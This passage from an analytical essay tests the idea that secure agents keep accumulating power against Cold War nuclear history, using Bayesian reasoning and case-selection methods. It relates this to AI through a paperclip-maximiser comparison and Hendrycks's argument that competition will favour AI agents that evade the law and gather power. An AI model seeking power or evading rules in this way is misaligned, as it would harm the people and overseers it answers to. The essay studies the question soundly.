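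Domestic politics may explain more of the buildup. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had proposed 950 missiles. In a much-repeated account of a White House meeting, Kennedy's advisers said that about half as many would do as well. McNamara agreed, but said he had proposed 950 because Congress would not tolerate fewer. If the account is accurate, he did not think the United States needed that many for any purpose abroad.

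The intelligence errors were also partly self-serving. Sagan cites literature in which bureaucracies encourage extreme views of foreign threats to win support for their weapons. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, also gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet numbers. Misperception and rivalry between the services can therefore be part of the same process.

### Prestige and promises

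Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, argues that states may race for prestige as well as security, and that the two kinds of race can differ in what states buy, when they compete and which states take part. Her main example is the Space Race between the superpowers. In Sagan's norms model, weapons can similarly serve as national symbols, like flags, national airlines and Olympic teams. A government may want a nuclear programme because it believes that a modern state has one.

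A weapon can bring a state prestige only if other states know about it. In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever, which was too unwieldy for much military use but drew attention worldwide. During the Cold War, the United States kept secret the size of its stockpile and how well it could track Soviet submarines. Prestige can help explain the giant bomb and the Soviet wish for parity in SALT, which counted launchers openly. It is a poor explanation for secret American counterforce, the most promising example of a state accumulating more power than its security required.

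Promises to allies are closer to what the accumulation hypothesis predicts. A state that has promised to defend its allies must persuade both them and its enemy that it would risk its own cities to do so. Sagan notes that realists think Britain and France built their own weapons because the threat of Soviet retaliation against the United States had made the American promise less believable. Rosenberg, in remarks on the Naval History and Heritage Command's website, says that between 1945 and 1960 the West increasingly relied on nuclear weapons to defend against both conventional and nuclear Soviet forces.

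In 1979 NATO agreed to place 572 new American missiles in Western Europe. American submarines and ICBMs could already reach the Soviet Union, so these missiles added little to what the United States could destroy. Their main purpose was to reassure Europeans who doubted that an American president would fire missiles from American soil to defend them. The United States gave up the missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty in return for the removal of the Soviet missiles that had worried the Europeans.

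If promises to allies drive an arsenal, it should grow when the allies doubt those promises and shrink when their doubts ease. These missiles fit that pattern. The United States was using power as a means to reassure its allies, a goal that many agents don't have. The episode therefore gives some support to the claim that power is useful, but less to the claim that secure agents will gather it whatever their goals.

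### Technology with its own momentum

One explanation is that engineers improve weapons because they can, and the state finds a use for the results later. On this account, Sagan writes, nuclear programmes are "solutions looking for a problem". He describes scientists in state laboratories who favour new weapons because the work is technically exciting and brings in money and prestige, and who then look for sponsors in the armed forces.

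South Africa is his clearest example. Its Atomic Energy Board began research on nuclear explosives in 1971 on the authority of the minister of mines, and the scientists involved said they had wanted them for mining. They did not consult the armed forces about the design, and their first device was too large for an aircraft to deliver. The government worked out a strategy for the bombs only later, and explained it as a response to Soviet expansion.

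Missile accuracy is a disputed case, even though American missiles became more accurate with each generation. In *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of missile guidance, MacKenzie argues that this improvement came from particular pressures and politics and was not a natural or inevitable result of technical change. Airliners used related instruments to navigate, but their makers concentrated on reliability and cost because airlines had little use for the accuracy that a missile needs to hit a silo.

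The comparison also suggests how to tell technical momentum from purpose. If engineers are in charge, weapons should improve whether or not a customer wants the improvements, and the reason for having the weapon should come afterwards, as it did in South Africa. Missile accuracy improved where somebody wanted accurate missiles. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, explains that a superpower might want such advances because a major innovation can change the balance of power. She argues that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, might have greatly devalued Soviet nuclear forces if it had succeeded. Technical momentum is therefore one of the weaker explanations of American counterforce, although the demand for accuracy may have come from one of the armed services rather than from the government as a whole.

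### Did the superpowers react to each other?

Statistics might show whether each superpower was arming in response to the other. The standard model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began to write equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in World War I. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

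dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which they change. The terms k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The terms a and b measure "fatigue", the drag that each country's existing arms put on further growth, and g and h are the two countries' standing grievances. When all of these are positive and ab is greater than kl, both arsenals settle at fixed levels, and the first country's level is (bg + kh) / (ab − kl). When kl is greater than ab, the reactions outweigh the fatigue and both arsenals grow without limit.

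Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support for the model. Smith objects that quite different causes can produce the same growth. Suppose two identical countries have no grievances, a reaction of 0.15 and a fatigue of 0.10. Each country's spending then grows at 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, or about 5% a year. Two defence ministries that each add 5% a year, regardless of what the other spends, would produce the same curves.

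Later researchers tried to estimate the reactions directly. Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan had seemed to be an exception because their military spending followed a fairly stable pattern from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both countries went nuclear. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith found a long-run link between Greek and Turkish military spending in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* (2005), but it did not fit Richardson's model.

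Studies of the superpowers have produced conflicting results. RAND's *Defense budget interactions revisited* (1977) refitted a model of the American, Soviet and Chinese defence budgets using new CIA estimates of Soviet spending. Neither of its two statistical methods gave results that could help the United States choose a strategy, and the study recommended looking at particular areas of competition instead.

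McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, got a more positive result from a different kind of model, in which American and Soviet military spending, diplomatic hostility and American national income could each depend on past values of all of them. They concluded that the two states' policies were close to those of single rational actors, each forming reasonable expectations of what the other would do. Such a state may respond to an expected threat before it appears, and a simple test for reactions could miss that response.

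Aboughoushe observed in *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis* (1992) that most quantitative studies had found overwhelmingly domestic causes on both sides. He thought they had tested incomplete models on the wrong data, because they used total spending when the superpowers were competing over particular weapons. He applied a new model to annual counts of deployed strategic warheads. He found that the two countries reacted to each other over submarine warheads from 1972 to 1987, and strongly, though unequally, over ICBM warheads from 1960 to 1971. He found no reaction when he combined all strategic warheads from 1967 to 1984.

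The National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action Reaction” Arms Race Narrative* (2021) rejects the view that the United States led a "mindless" cycle of action and reaction. The institute complains that opponents of current American nuclear modernisation rely on this view, so it is taking part in a policy dispute. Even if the institute is right, the arsenals could have resulted from domestic causes, deliberate strategy or both.

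In any of these tests, a strong reaction suggests insecurity, but the lack of one doesn't favour the domestic explanations over the accumulation hypothesis. A state that gathers power whatever its rival does would have a k close to zero, and so would an air force that grows whatever the enemy does. The positive result for submarines counts slightly against the accumulation hypothesis. Retaliation depended heavily on submarines, and the two countries were reacting to each other's submarines in years when, by the usual dating, both were already secure.

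### What a rival cause does to the odds

The running example can show how much a rival cause weakens the evidence. It assumed that the probability of a build-up was 0.8 if the accumulation hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. The 0.2 included some other reasons to build. Suppose, again for illustration, that it left out service rivalry, and that this rivalry alone would produce a build-up half the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true and independently of everything else.

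A state then avoids a build-up only if neither the original causes nor service rivalry produces one.

- If the hypothesis is true, this happens with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the probability of a build-up is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.
- If the hypothesis is false, it happens with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the probability of a build-up is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6). Someone who began at even odds moves to 60% instead of 80%, and the sceptic who began at 10% moves to about 14% instead of 31%.

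Service rivalry makes a build-up weaker evidence for the hypothesis. Of 100 worlds where the hypothesis is true, 80 have a build-up without service rivalry, and rivalry causes one in half of the other 20, making 90. Of 100 worlds where the hypothesis is false, 20 have a build-up without rivalry, and rivalry causes one in half of the other 80, making 60. Rivalry adds 40 build-ups where the hypothesis is false and only 10 where it is true, because more of the worlds where it is false had no build-up to begin with.

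A second independent cause of the same strength would raise the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.8 and lower the ratio to about 1.2. But the causes on the list overlap, so it would be a mistake to halve the remaining gap to 1 for each one. The Air Force's high estimates of Soviet missiles, for instance, fall under both misperception and service rivalry.

More detailed evidence can raise the ratio again. If the rival cause were prestige and the weapons were secret, prestige could not have produced them, and the ratio would return to 4. Of the causes above, service rivalry and target lists are the hardest to rule out this way, because they could produce weapons that were open or secret, in large or small numbers. The figure of one half may be too low for the American build-up of the 1950s. It may be too high for American counterforce in the 1970s and 1980s, since at least one important weapon went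 ahead despite its own service's reluctance.

### Are the bureaux power-seekers themselves?

A defender of the accumulation hypothesis can reply that these explanations are examples of it. SAC wanted more bombers, the Navy wanted the strategic mission and laboratories wanted money. If organisations with different purposes all tried to grow, perhaps they did so because size and money helped each achieve its own. On this view, the organisations inside the state were also agents seeking power.

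This objection is partly right. Budgets help most organisations with most of their aims, and the domestic explanation would be much less plausible if they didn't. But the hypothesis is about agents whose survival is assured, and it is doubtful that these organisations felt secure. The Navy made its bid in 1959 after losing ground to the Air Force. Sagan gives a similar account of India's nuclear industry, which allied itself with supporters of the bomb to justify its existence after its civilian programme ran into cost overruns and safety problems.

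The reply also changes which cases are relevant, because if the agents are bureaux, we need to know what secure bureaux usually do, including the many that have nothing to do with weapons. Studying SAC and the Soviet missile designers would be a poor way to learn this, since they are famous because they grew. Most people also already believed that bureaux seek larger budgets, so another example should hardly change their minds.

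The bureaux and the state also gained different things. SAC gained aircraft, money and influence in Washington, while the United States paid for warheads that its own leaders sometimes thought it didn't need. If the bureaux were seeking power, that explains the arsenals without showing that the state was seeking power too.

The defender might answer that a state made up of competing bureaux can still behave like one agent. McGinnis and Williams cite Christopher Achen's 1988 conference paper, "A State with Bureaucratic Politics Is Representable As a Unitary Rational Actor". But such a representation could describe a state that wants warheads for their own sake as easily as one that wants them as a means to something else, and instrumental convergence is a claim about the second. The reply therefore shifts the argument from what secure states do with power to what organisations do when they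 compete for money.

### Which of these causes could an artificial agent share?

The rival explanations also differ in whether they could apply to a single artificial agent, with no armed services or voters inside it.

| Cause | What it requires | In a single artificial agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target lists | A rule that turns a list of tasks into a demand for resources | Possible |
| Service rivalry | Parts that compete for a shared budget | Only if the agent has such parts |
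| Industry and elections | Firms, jobs and voters | No, though its developer may face them |
| Misperception | Incomplete information about a rival | Possible |
| Prestige | An audience whose opinion matters | Only if its goals depend on one |
| Promises to allies | Others whom it must protect | Possible, if its goals include this |
| Technical momentum | Designers who look for uses for their work | No, though its developer may employ them |

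Service rivalry, industry and elections depend on people whose interests differ from the state's. To the extent that these forces produced the arsenals, the arsenals are evidence about large organisations and only weak evidence about a single agent with one set of goals. They may be more relevant to a group of artificial agents that compete for computing power, or to the companies that build such agents.

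Misperception could easily affect an artificial agent, since any agent may overestimate a rival. But, as with states, this is a reason to expect agents that feel insecure to accumulate power, not secure ones.

The target lists come closest to Bostrom's argument. His paperclip maker keeps acquiring resources to be more certain of how many it has made, much as SAC's planners would have needed more weapons to be 95% sure of destroying a target instead of 90%. Neither needs a rival faction to keep seeking more. But the paperclip maker wants certainty to serve its own goal, while in the American case the organisation that set the standard also received the weapons.

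## How much can two cases show?

The accumulation hypothesis is about what secure agents usually do, and the Cold War provides at most two such agents. To see the most that two cases could establish, we can assume that both superpowers were secure, kept gathering power, and did so because power is useful. All three points are disputed.

### Two out of two

Let p be the share of secure agents that go on accumulating. Someone with no idea what p is might start from a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n cases, all of which accumulated, Bayes' rule gives:

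average estimate of p = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

probability that p is below x = x^(n + 1)

For two cases out of two, the average value of p is 3/4. The 5% lower bound is the value that p has a 5% chance of falling below. Solving x³ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 0.37. For one case out of one, the average is 2/3, and solving x² = 0.05 gives a lower bound of about 0.22. The table adds two imaginary samples for comparison.

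| Secure agents that accumulated | Average estimate of p | 5% lower bound | Chance that p is above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases yet | 0.50 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 75% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 88% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 69% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 97% |

After two cases, it is still quite possible that most secure agents stop accumulating power. The estimate is also sensitive to a single new case. If a third secure state had stopped, the average would drop to 0.60, lower than after the first case alone.

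The starting point matters as much as the cases. Someone who already knew of two secure agents that had stopped seeking power would start with an average of 1/4, and the two superpowers would raise it only to 1/2.

### Did each superpower arm independently?

These figures assume that the two cases are independent, meaning that for any given p, what one state did has no bearing on what the other was likely to do. The superpowers don't fit this assumption well. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) reprints part of a September 1967 speech in which McNamara, then defence secretary, said that the two countries "mutually influence one another's strategic plans". He thought that a build-up by either side, or even a realistic prospect of one, was bound to trigger a reaction by the other.

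Critics of this theory still accepted some of the facts behind it. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, thought the term "arms race" was misleading, but described each country as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's weapons programmes.

The later American programmes are the most important example, because American counterforce in the 1970s and 1980s otherwise looks like the best case of a secure state gathering more power. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s as largely a reaction to new Soviet missiles. Americans feared that these missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos, and this fear helped produce the MX missile, the Trident II and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative.

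Some evidence, though, suggests that the two states were not simply reacting to each other. Harold Brown, who was defence secretary under President Carter, complained that the Soviet Union built up its forces whether the United States was building or slowing down. Wohlstetter (1974) compared American defence secretaries' forecasts of Soviet deployments with the actual deployments. The actual number was above the middle of the forecast range in 49 of 51 cases, and above the top in 42. In those cases, at least, the United States was not responding to an inflated forecast, although it could still have been responding to missiles that existed. The two stockpiles also moved in opposite directions for most of the period after 1967, which would be odd if each state simply copied the other.

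Two cases can be linked even if neither copies the other. The National Security Archive (2021), introducing documents from the middle of the Cold War, observes that neither superpower wanted to be "inferior" and that both sought an advantage. The superpowers were in the same contest at the same time, with similar technology, so anything peculiar to that contest affected both. Anthropologists have long had a similar difficulty, known as Galton's problem. If one society got a custom from another, the two are not separate tests of a theory about that custom.

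In the running example, the probability of a build-up is 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the two states decide independently, the probability of two build-ups is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 16, so someone who began at even odds should now give the hypothesis a probability of 94%. If the second state always does what the first does, its build-up adds no evidence, the ratio stays at 4, and the same person should give the hypothesis a probability of 80%.

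The truth is probably between these extremes. Suppose the second state copies the first in half of its decisions and makes the rest independently.

- If the hypothesis is true, the probability of two build-ups is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72.
- If it is false, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12.

The ratio is 6, much closer to 4 than to 16. If the hypothesis were false, two states would rarely both build up independently, but copying makes two build-ups much more likely. Of 100 pairs of states in worlds where the hypothesis is false, 12 would show two build-ups, 10 of them because one state copied the other.

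The 94% is higher than the 88% in the table because the running example allows only two possible shares, 0.8 and 0.2. The uniform prior also allows shares just above and just below one half, and two cases are weak evidence for one over the other.

*Designing Social Inquiry* (King, Keohane and Verba 1994), a standard textbook on research methods in political science, advises against discarding cases because they depend on each other. A second case adds something unless we could have predicted it perfectly from the first. The book also recommends asking why the cases depend on each other. If each superpower armed because it feared the other, that fear both links the two cases and is a rival explanation for the arming. The 0.2 is then too low, and the ratio for even the first case is less than 4.

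### More causes than countries

Lijphart (1971), in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, sums up the problem with comparing a few countries as "many variables, small number of cases". In an example from King and colleagues, a researcher studies three projects in which pairs of countries built a weapon together, and lists seven plausible reasons why such projects succeed. The researcher can't tell from three outcomes which of the seven reasons mattered, however carefully they describe the projects, because almost any answer fits.

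The superpowers are a worse case because there are only two of them, too few to distinguish between the possible causes of their arsenals. The general usefulness of power is one possible cause, but there are at least seven others, from target lists to technical momentum.

King and colleagues use a single equation to show why this is hopeless without more information. Suppose an outcome of 35 comes from two causes, present in amounts 3 and 5, whose effects per unit are a and b. Then:

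35 = 3a + 5b

The equation 3a + 5b = 35 holds if a = 10 and b = 1, but also if a = 5 and b = 4. It even holds if a = −10 and b = 13, in which case the first cause reduced the outcome. If 35 were the size of a stockpile, a might be the effect of seeking power as a means and b the effect of rivalry between the armed services. We could not tell from the size of the stockpile which was responsible.

Both superpowers had ambitious armed services, large weapons industries, allies to reassure and a powerful enemy, so adding a third state with all of these would do little to show which of them led to the large arsenals. The differences between the two are more useful. The Soviet Union had no contested elections and still built the larger arsenal, so a state doesn't need such elections to end up with tens of thousands of warheads.

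One of Lijphart's suggestions is to compare one country with itself at different times, because a country usually differs less from its own past than from another country. For the United States, the result is mixed, because its stockpile stopped growing within a few years of the country becoming secure, but its counterforce kept improving. The comparison adds observations but doesn't settle which kind of power matters.

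### What one country's records can add

In 1975 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued, more hopefully, that even a single case can provide many observations for testing a theory. For example, a theory about why a state armed usually has implications for who asked for the weapons, what they could hit and when the orders came. Each implication can be checked against the evidence, which could contradict the theory. *Building in Degrees of Freedom Analysis in Case Study Research* (2016) applies a technique based on his proposal to business marketing, comparing how well four theories of group decision-making fit what organisations did.

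King and colleagues agree that a single country can supply many observations, as long as the process being studied takes place in the units the researcher picks. A researcher can't use local councils in India, for instance, to test a theory of why states build nuclear weapons, because the councils don't make that decision.

In process tracing, political scientists search a single case for evidence that distinguishes between its possible causes. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) explains Stephen Van Evera's four tests for such evidence and illustrates them with a Sherlock Holmes story.

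| Test | If the hypothesis passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It gains a little, and its rivals lose a little | It loses a little |
| Hoop | It stays in the running, and its rivals lose somewhat | It is out |
| Smoking gun | It gains strong support, and its rivals lose a lot | It may still be true |
| Doubly decisive | It is confirmed, and its rivals are out | It is out |

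One suspect in the story was carrying a possible murder weapon, which kept him under suspicion but didn't prove his guilt. This was a hoop test, which checks for evidence that is almost certain to appear if the hypothesis is true. A smoking-gun test checks for evidence that is very unlikely to appear if the hypothesis is false. Doubly decisive tests, which do both, are rare in social science, but several weaker tests together can have the same effect.

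The Soviet missile programme of the 1970s is a good case for testing whether a superpower kept accumulating power after it was secure. From 1974 the Soviet Union deployed missiles that each carried several warheads, and at one stage it was adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. In 1976 Team B, a panel that the American government set up to reassess its intelligence, concluded that Moscow wanted to be able to disarm the United States in a first strike. If that was the aim, and if Soviet retaliation was already assured, the Soviet Union was seeking more power than its security required. The rival view is that Soviet leaders wanted a force that could survive an attack and retaliate, in which case they were still trying to become secure.

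Podvig tested these readings against Soviet records that became available after the Cold War, including the papers of the defence official Vitalii Kataev. He describes a dispute in the late 1960s and early 1970s, known as the "small civil war", over whether to keep the existing missiles in their vulnerable silos or pay for missiles that could survive an attack. Keeping the existing missiles there made sense only if the Soviet Union fired first. The leadership chose new missiles in hardened silos, which Podvig interprets as a decision to rely on retaliation.

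The same records also show how accurate the missiles were. To disarm the United States, the Soviet Union needed warheads that could land close enough to destroy missile silos, so accuracy is a hoop test for Team B's reading. American intelligence first put the typical miss distance of the new missiles at about 470 metres and later at 400, but the Soviet figures were 650 to 700 metres. The improved versions deployed from 1979 missed by about 350 to 430 metres, while the Americans believed they missed by 220 to 280. By the index K, a warhead that misses by 400 metres is between a third and a half as effective against a silo as one of equal yield that misses by 220 to 280. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

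Team B's hypothesis does badly in this test but doesn't fail it completely. Greater accuracy was a main goal of the improved missiles, so the Soviet Union may have wanted to threaten American silos but lacked the technology. Collier allows for this kind of doubt by noting that the same evidence can be a hoop test under one set of assumptions and a straw in the wind under another.

A numerical example shows how much the conclusion depends on that assumption. Suppose a state seeking secure retaliation would harden its silos with probability 0.9, and a state seeking a first strike would do so with probability 0.5, since it too might want to protect its missiles. Suppose also that the missiles would be this inaccurate with probability 0.8 if the state sought retaliation and 0.4 if it sought a first strike. The likelihood ratios in favour of retaliation are 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for hardening and 0.8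 / 0.4 = 2 for inaccuracy. If the clues are independent, the combined ratio is 3.6, which raises the probability that the state sought retaliation from 50% to 78%. But a reader who thinks Soviet engineers could not have made the missiles more accurate would raise the 0.4 to 0.8. The ratio for inaccuracy is then 1, and the probability of retaliation is only 64%.

Fairfield and Charman (2017) explain how to use explicit probabilities in this way in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*. They caution that nobody can specify the probabilities unambiguously, but they think the exercise is worth doing, partly because it shows exactly where two scholars disagree. In this case, the disagreement is over what Soviet engineers could have built.

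If Podvig is right, the largest build-up after 1967 was mostly an attempt by the Soviet Union to ensure that it could retaliate if attacked, so it is not a clear case of a state arming beyond what its security required. The United States may not be a clear case either, because its programmes of the 1980s were largely a response to a Soviet threat that US intelligence had overestimated. The sample may therefore contain only one clear case, or none.

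American records also contain a more direct statement of motive. Arms Control Wonk prints part of a private conversation from December 1962, in which McNamara advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it". He said the estimates were uncertain and the United States could not risk having too small a force. When Kennedy asked whether the weapons would deter, McNamara said that this was their main purpose and that they would also give the government confidence in its deterrent. This counts against the idea that he wanted the extra missiles only to satisfy Congress, though the motive he gave was still security, with a very large margin for error.

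Even with good records, we can explain only the decisions of one state. Mahoney describes these tests as a way to draw causal conclusions about the case under study. Dowding notes that researchers often present a single case as a model of how something works elsewhere. Supporting that broader claim requires evidence from elsewhere, which Soviet documents cannot provide.

### Are secure states a hard test?

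Harry Eckstein, an American political scientist, argued in 1975 that one well-chosen case can test a theory as well as many cases can. The best choice is a least-likely case, one that seems on other grounds unlikely to fit the theory, because a theory that fits it anyway has passed a hard test.

This could work because a single case can have a high likelihood ratio. Suppose a state would keep building with probability 0.8 if the accumulation hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, so this one case would provide as much evidence as two independent cases in the running example.

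King and colleagues accept that the difficulty of a test matters, but doubt that a single observation can ever be decisive. Most outcomes have several possible causes, researchers make measurement errors, and chance affects everything that states do. All three objections apply to the two superpowers. There are many rival causes, scholars disagree about how to measure both security and power, and a chance event such as the outcome of a close election could change a weapons programme.

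Treating secure states as a hard test has some merit. Fear for survival is the most obvious reason to arm, and a secure second strike is supposed to remove that fear, so we might expect a secure state to stop arming.

Secure states may be a hard test of the accumulation hypothesis in general, but the two superpowers were a fairly easy one, because a least-likely case needs more than the absence of one motive. Both were rich and had a powerful enemy, and their armed services and weapons industries wanted more business. Anyone who knew these facts in 1960 would have expected more weapons whether or not the hypothesis was true. In the running example, service rivalry alone cut the ratio to 1.5.

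The United States in the 1990s was closer to a least-likely case for the accumulation hypothesis, because the collapse of its main enemy also weakened its armed services' argument for more warheads. The hypothesis failed this harder test if we measure power in warheads rather than counterforce capability.

### What one clear case would prove

Some of the disagreement about the superpowers comes from running together three claims of very different strength.

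The first claim is that security always ends accumulation. One clear exception refutes it, however many states conform. Lijphart says that a single case can't disprove an established generalisation, but he means generalisations about what tends to happen, which allow for exceptions. Few defenders of the nuclear revolution would claim this much, since Waltz himself thought that governments could build too many weapons out of folly.

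The second claim is that a state can keep accumulating power after it is secure. This is the first claim in reverse, so the same clear case would establish it. But even the best candidate, American counterforce in the 1970s and 1980s, is open to doubt, because the United States feared for its missile silos and may still have been seeking security. The accumulation hypothesis also requires that the state wanted the power as a means to its goals, which is harder to show than the build-up itself.

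The third claim, which is the one the hypothesis makes, is that accumulation past security usually happens. Under a uniform prior, the chance that p is above one half starts at 50%. On the most generous reading, two cases out of two raise it to 88%. That would be a useful gain, but it requires both cases to be clear, independent and representative. With only one clear case the chance is 75%, and with none it stays at 50%.

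It would take four out of four independent cases to bring the 5% lower bound above one half. King and colleagues suggest that even the simplest research situations probably require more than five observations, but fewer than twenty. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Several of them armed against one another, and some may not have a secure second-strike capability, so nuclear history probably can't provide enough independent cases to show what secure states usually do.

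## Were the two superpowers picked because they fit?

Two cases would be weak evidence about secure agents even if they had been chosen at random, and these two were not. People who write about arms races choose the United States and the Soviet Union because their arsenals were enormous, which is what the accumulation hypothesis predicts. Choosing cases because they show the result one wants to explain is called selection on the outcome, or on the dependent variable.

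### What changed when Geddes added the missing countries

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, retested well-known arguments in political science on cases that the original studies had left out. In her simplest example, scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries had grown so fast usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept tight control over workers and unions, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. They assumed, without checking, that slow-growing countries repressed labour less.

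Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression, using the U.S. State Department's human rights reports, and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. The five favourite countries showed no relationship between the two, since all scored high on both. Among East Asian countries, repression seemed to account for 56% of the variation in growth. When she included slow-growing countries from the rest of the developing world, the figure fell to 7%, and countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly, if anything.

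The East Asian result was misleading because the region's economies grew by 5.2% a year on average, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. Choosing the region was therefore almost the same as choosing fast-growing economies. Geddes didn't claim to have refuted the theory, because controlling for other causes of growth might still reveal an effect.

Geddes found a similar problem in Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, which rests mainly on France, Russia and China. One of its claims is that foreign threats and defeats in war help cause revolutions. In nine Latin American countries that had the social conditions the theory requires, Geddes counted eight serious military defeats. A revolution followed only one of them within twenty years.

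### Famous because they were large

The accumulation hypothesis is about how many secure agents keep accumulating. Starting from the largest arsenals shows only how many of the biggest accumulators were secure. Both superpowers could have been secure and heavily armed even if every other secure state had stopped at a few hundred warheads.

The running example shows how much this matters. Two independent build-ups gave a likelihood ratio of 16. Ten states have built nuclear weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that all ten were secure and decided independently, and that an observer hears only about the two largest arsenals. The observer will hear of two build-ups whenever at least two of the ten states kept building. If the hypothesis is true, this is almost certain. If it is false, each state has only a 0.2 chance of building on, but the probability of at least two build-ups is still:

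1 − 0.8^10 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9 = 0.62

The ratio is therefore about 1.6 instead of 16, and someone who began at even odds should move to 62%, not 94%.

One reasonable defense of choosing the superpowers is that they were the first two states to reach mutual assured destruction. A researcher who chose them for that reason would have selected on security, the supposed cause, rather than on the outcome, and Geddes allows any rule for choosing cases that is unrelated to the outcome. But a researcher applying this rule consistently would also have to include Britain and France, which have had missile submarines on patrol for more than fifty years and rarely come up in discussions of accumulation.

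The choice of dates can cause the same problem. Albert Hirschman argued that Chile's politicians and interest groups would learn to control inflation, based on a history that ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that they had learned. A history of the arms race that ended in 1986, when the world's stockpile peaked, would look like endless accumulation, but the world now has less than a fifth as many warheads as it did then.

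*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, adds that the problem should concern even researchers who don't want to generalise.

 The examples in *Insights and Pitfalls* include studies of international deterrence, so the warning applies to research on the superpowers too.

### How a state becomes a superpower

A researcher who ignored the size of the arsenals would still face a second selection effect, because a state becomes a superpower by accumulating power. Geddes describes this kind of process, in which "nature" removes the unsuccessful cases before anyone can choose a sample. Suppose that every state that failed to adopt some military innovation in the sixteenth century was conquered by its neighbours. We could not learn whether the innovation mattered from a random sample of eighteenth-century states, because all of them would have it.

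A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 20 of 100 states have a strong appetite for power, and each of these is ten times as likely as any other state to become the strongest. The chance that the strongest state has this appetite is then (20 × 10) / (20 × 10 + 80) = 71%, compared with 20% for a state chosen at random. The factor of ten may be too high, because the United States also owed its position to its size, its distance from other great powers and two world wars that ruined its competitors.

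A rising state's desire for power might disappear once it is safe, and selecting states that rose would then bias the comparison less. But the armed services and planning habits that helped it rise remain even after it has nuclear missile submarines to deter attack.

Waltz made competition part of his theory of international politics, arguing that states that look after themselves badly will suffer and may not survive, while others learn from their example and copy whatever works. Elimination removes restrained states from the sample, so the survivors look greedier than states in general. Restrained states that imitate their rivals stay in the sample, but their behavior then reflects the states around them rather than anything true of all agents.

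### How often did states die?

Research on "state death" can be used to check how severe the elimination was. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. *State Death* notes that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) reports that a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point.

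This apparently harsh selection would favour states that accumulate power only if power protected them from dying. Fazal (2004) tested this in *State Death in the International System* using event history analysis, which estimates what raises or lowers the risk of an event over time. She found a "tenuous" link between power and survival. Location mattered more. States caught between two rivals were much more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the territory first. Poland, for example, disappeared for over a century after Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it.

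Later work that defines states more broadly supports the same conclusion. In *How States Die*, Lemke (2025) includes "territorial contenders", which control land and people without diplomatic recognition. He finds that a state's strength is unrelated to its risk of death, and that states that win conflicts do not last longer. In a review of the book, Gleditsch notes that defeat does raise the risk of death, and thinks the findings fit the idea of an international society with rules better than they fit realism.

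The filter has also largely stopped working since 1945, because violent state death has almost ceased. Fazal attributes this mainly to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, she warned that the norm could fail. And about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

Competition between states was thus deadly for a long time without clearly favouring the powerful. This weakens the claim that the states alive in 1945 had survived because they accumulated power. But it doesn't make the two superpowers a representative sample, because a state can survive without becoming a leading power, as Luxembourg has.

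### Would artificial agents pass through a similar filter?

Someone who worries about AI might find this bias useful. If competition also determines which artificial agents gain influence, the agents that matter will be the ones that win, and the superpowers could be a reasonable guide to them.

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection is likely to shape AI in this way. Selection can happen without genes, wherever a population varies, traits carry over from one generation to the next, and some variants spread more than others. Companies and armed forces will use many different AI systems and copy the ones that work best. An agent that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to perform better, and agents that also gather power will do better still.

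Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whatever they intend. He adds that many generations of AI could pass within one human generation, and that careful developers can't solve the problem alone because less careful ones would outcompete them.

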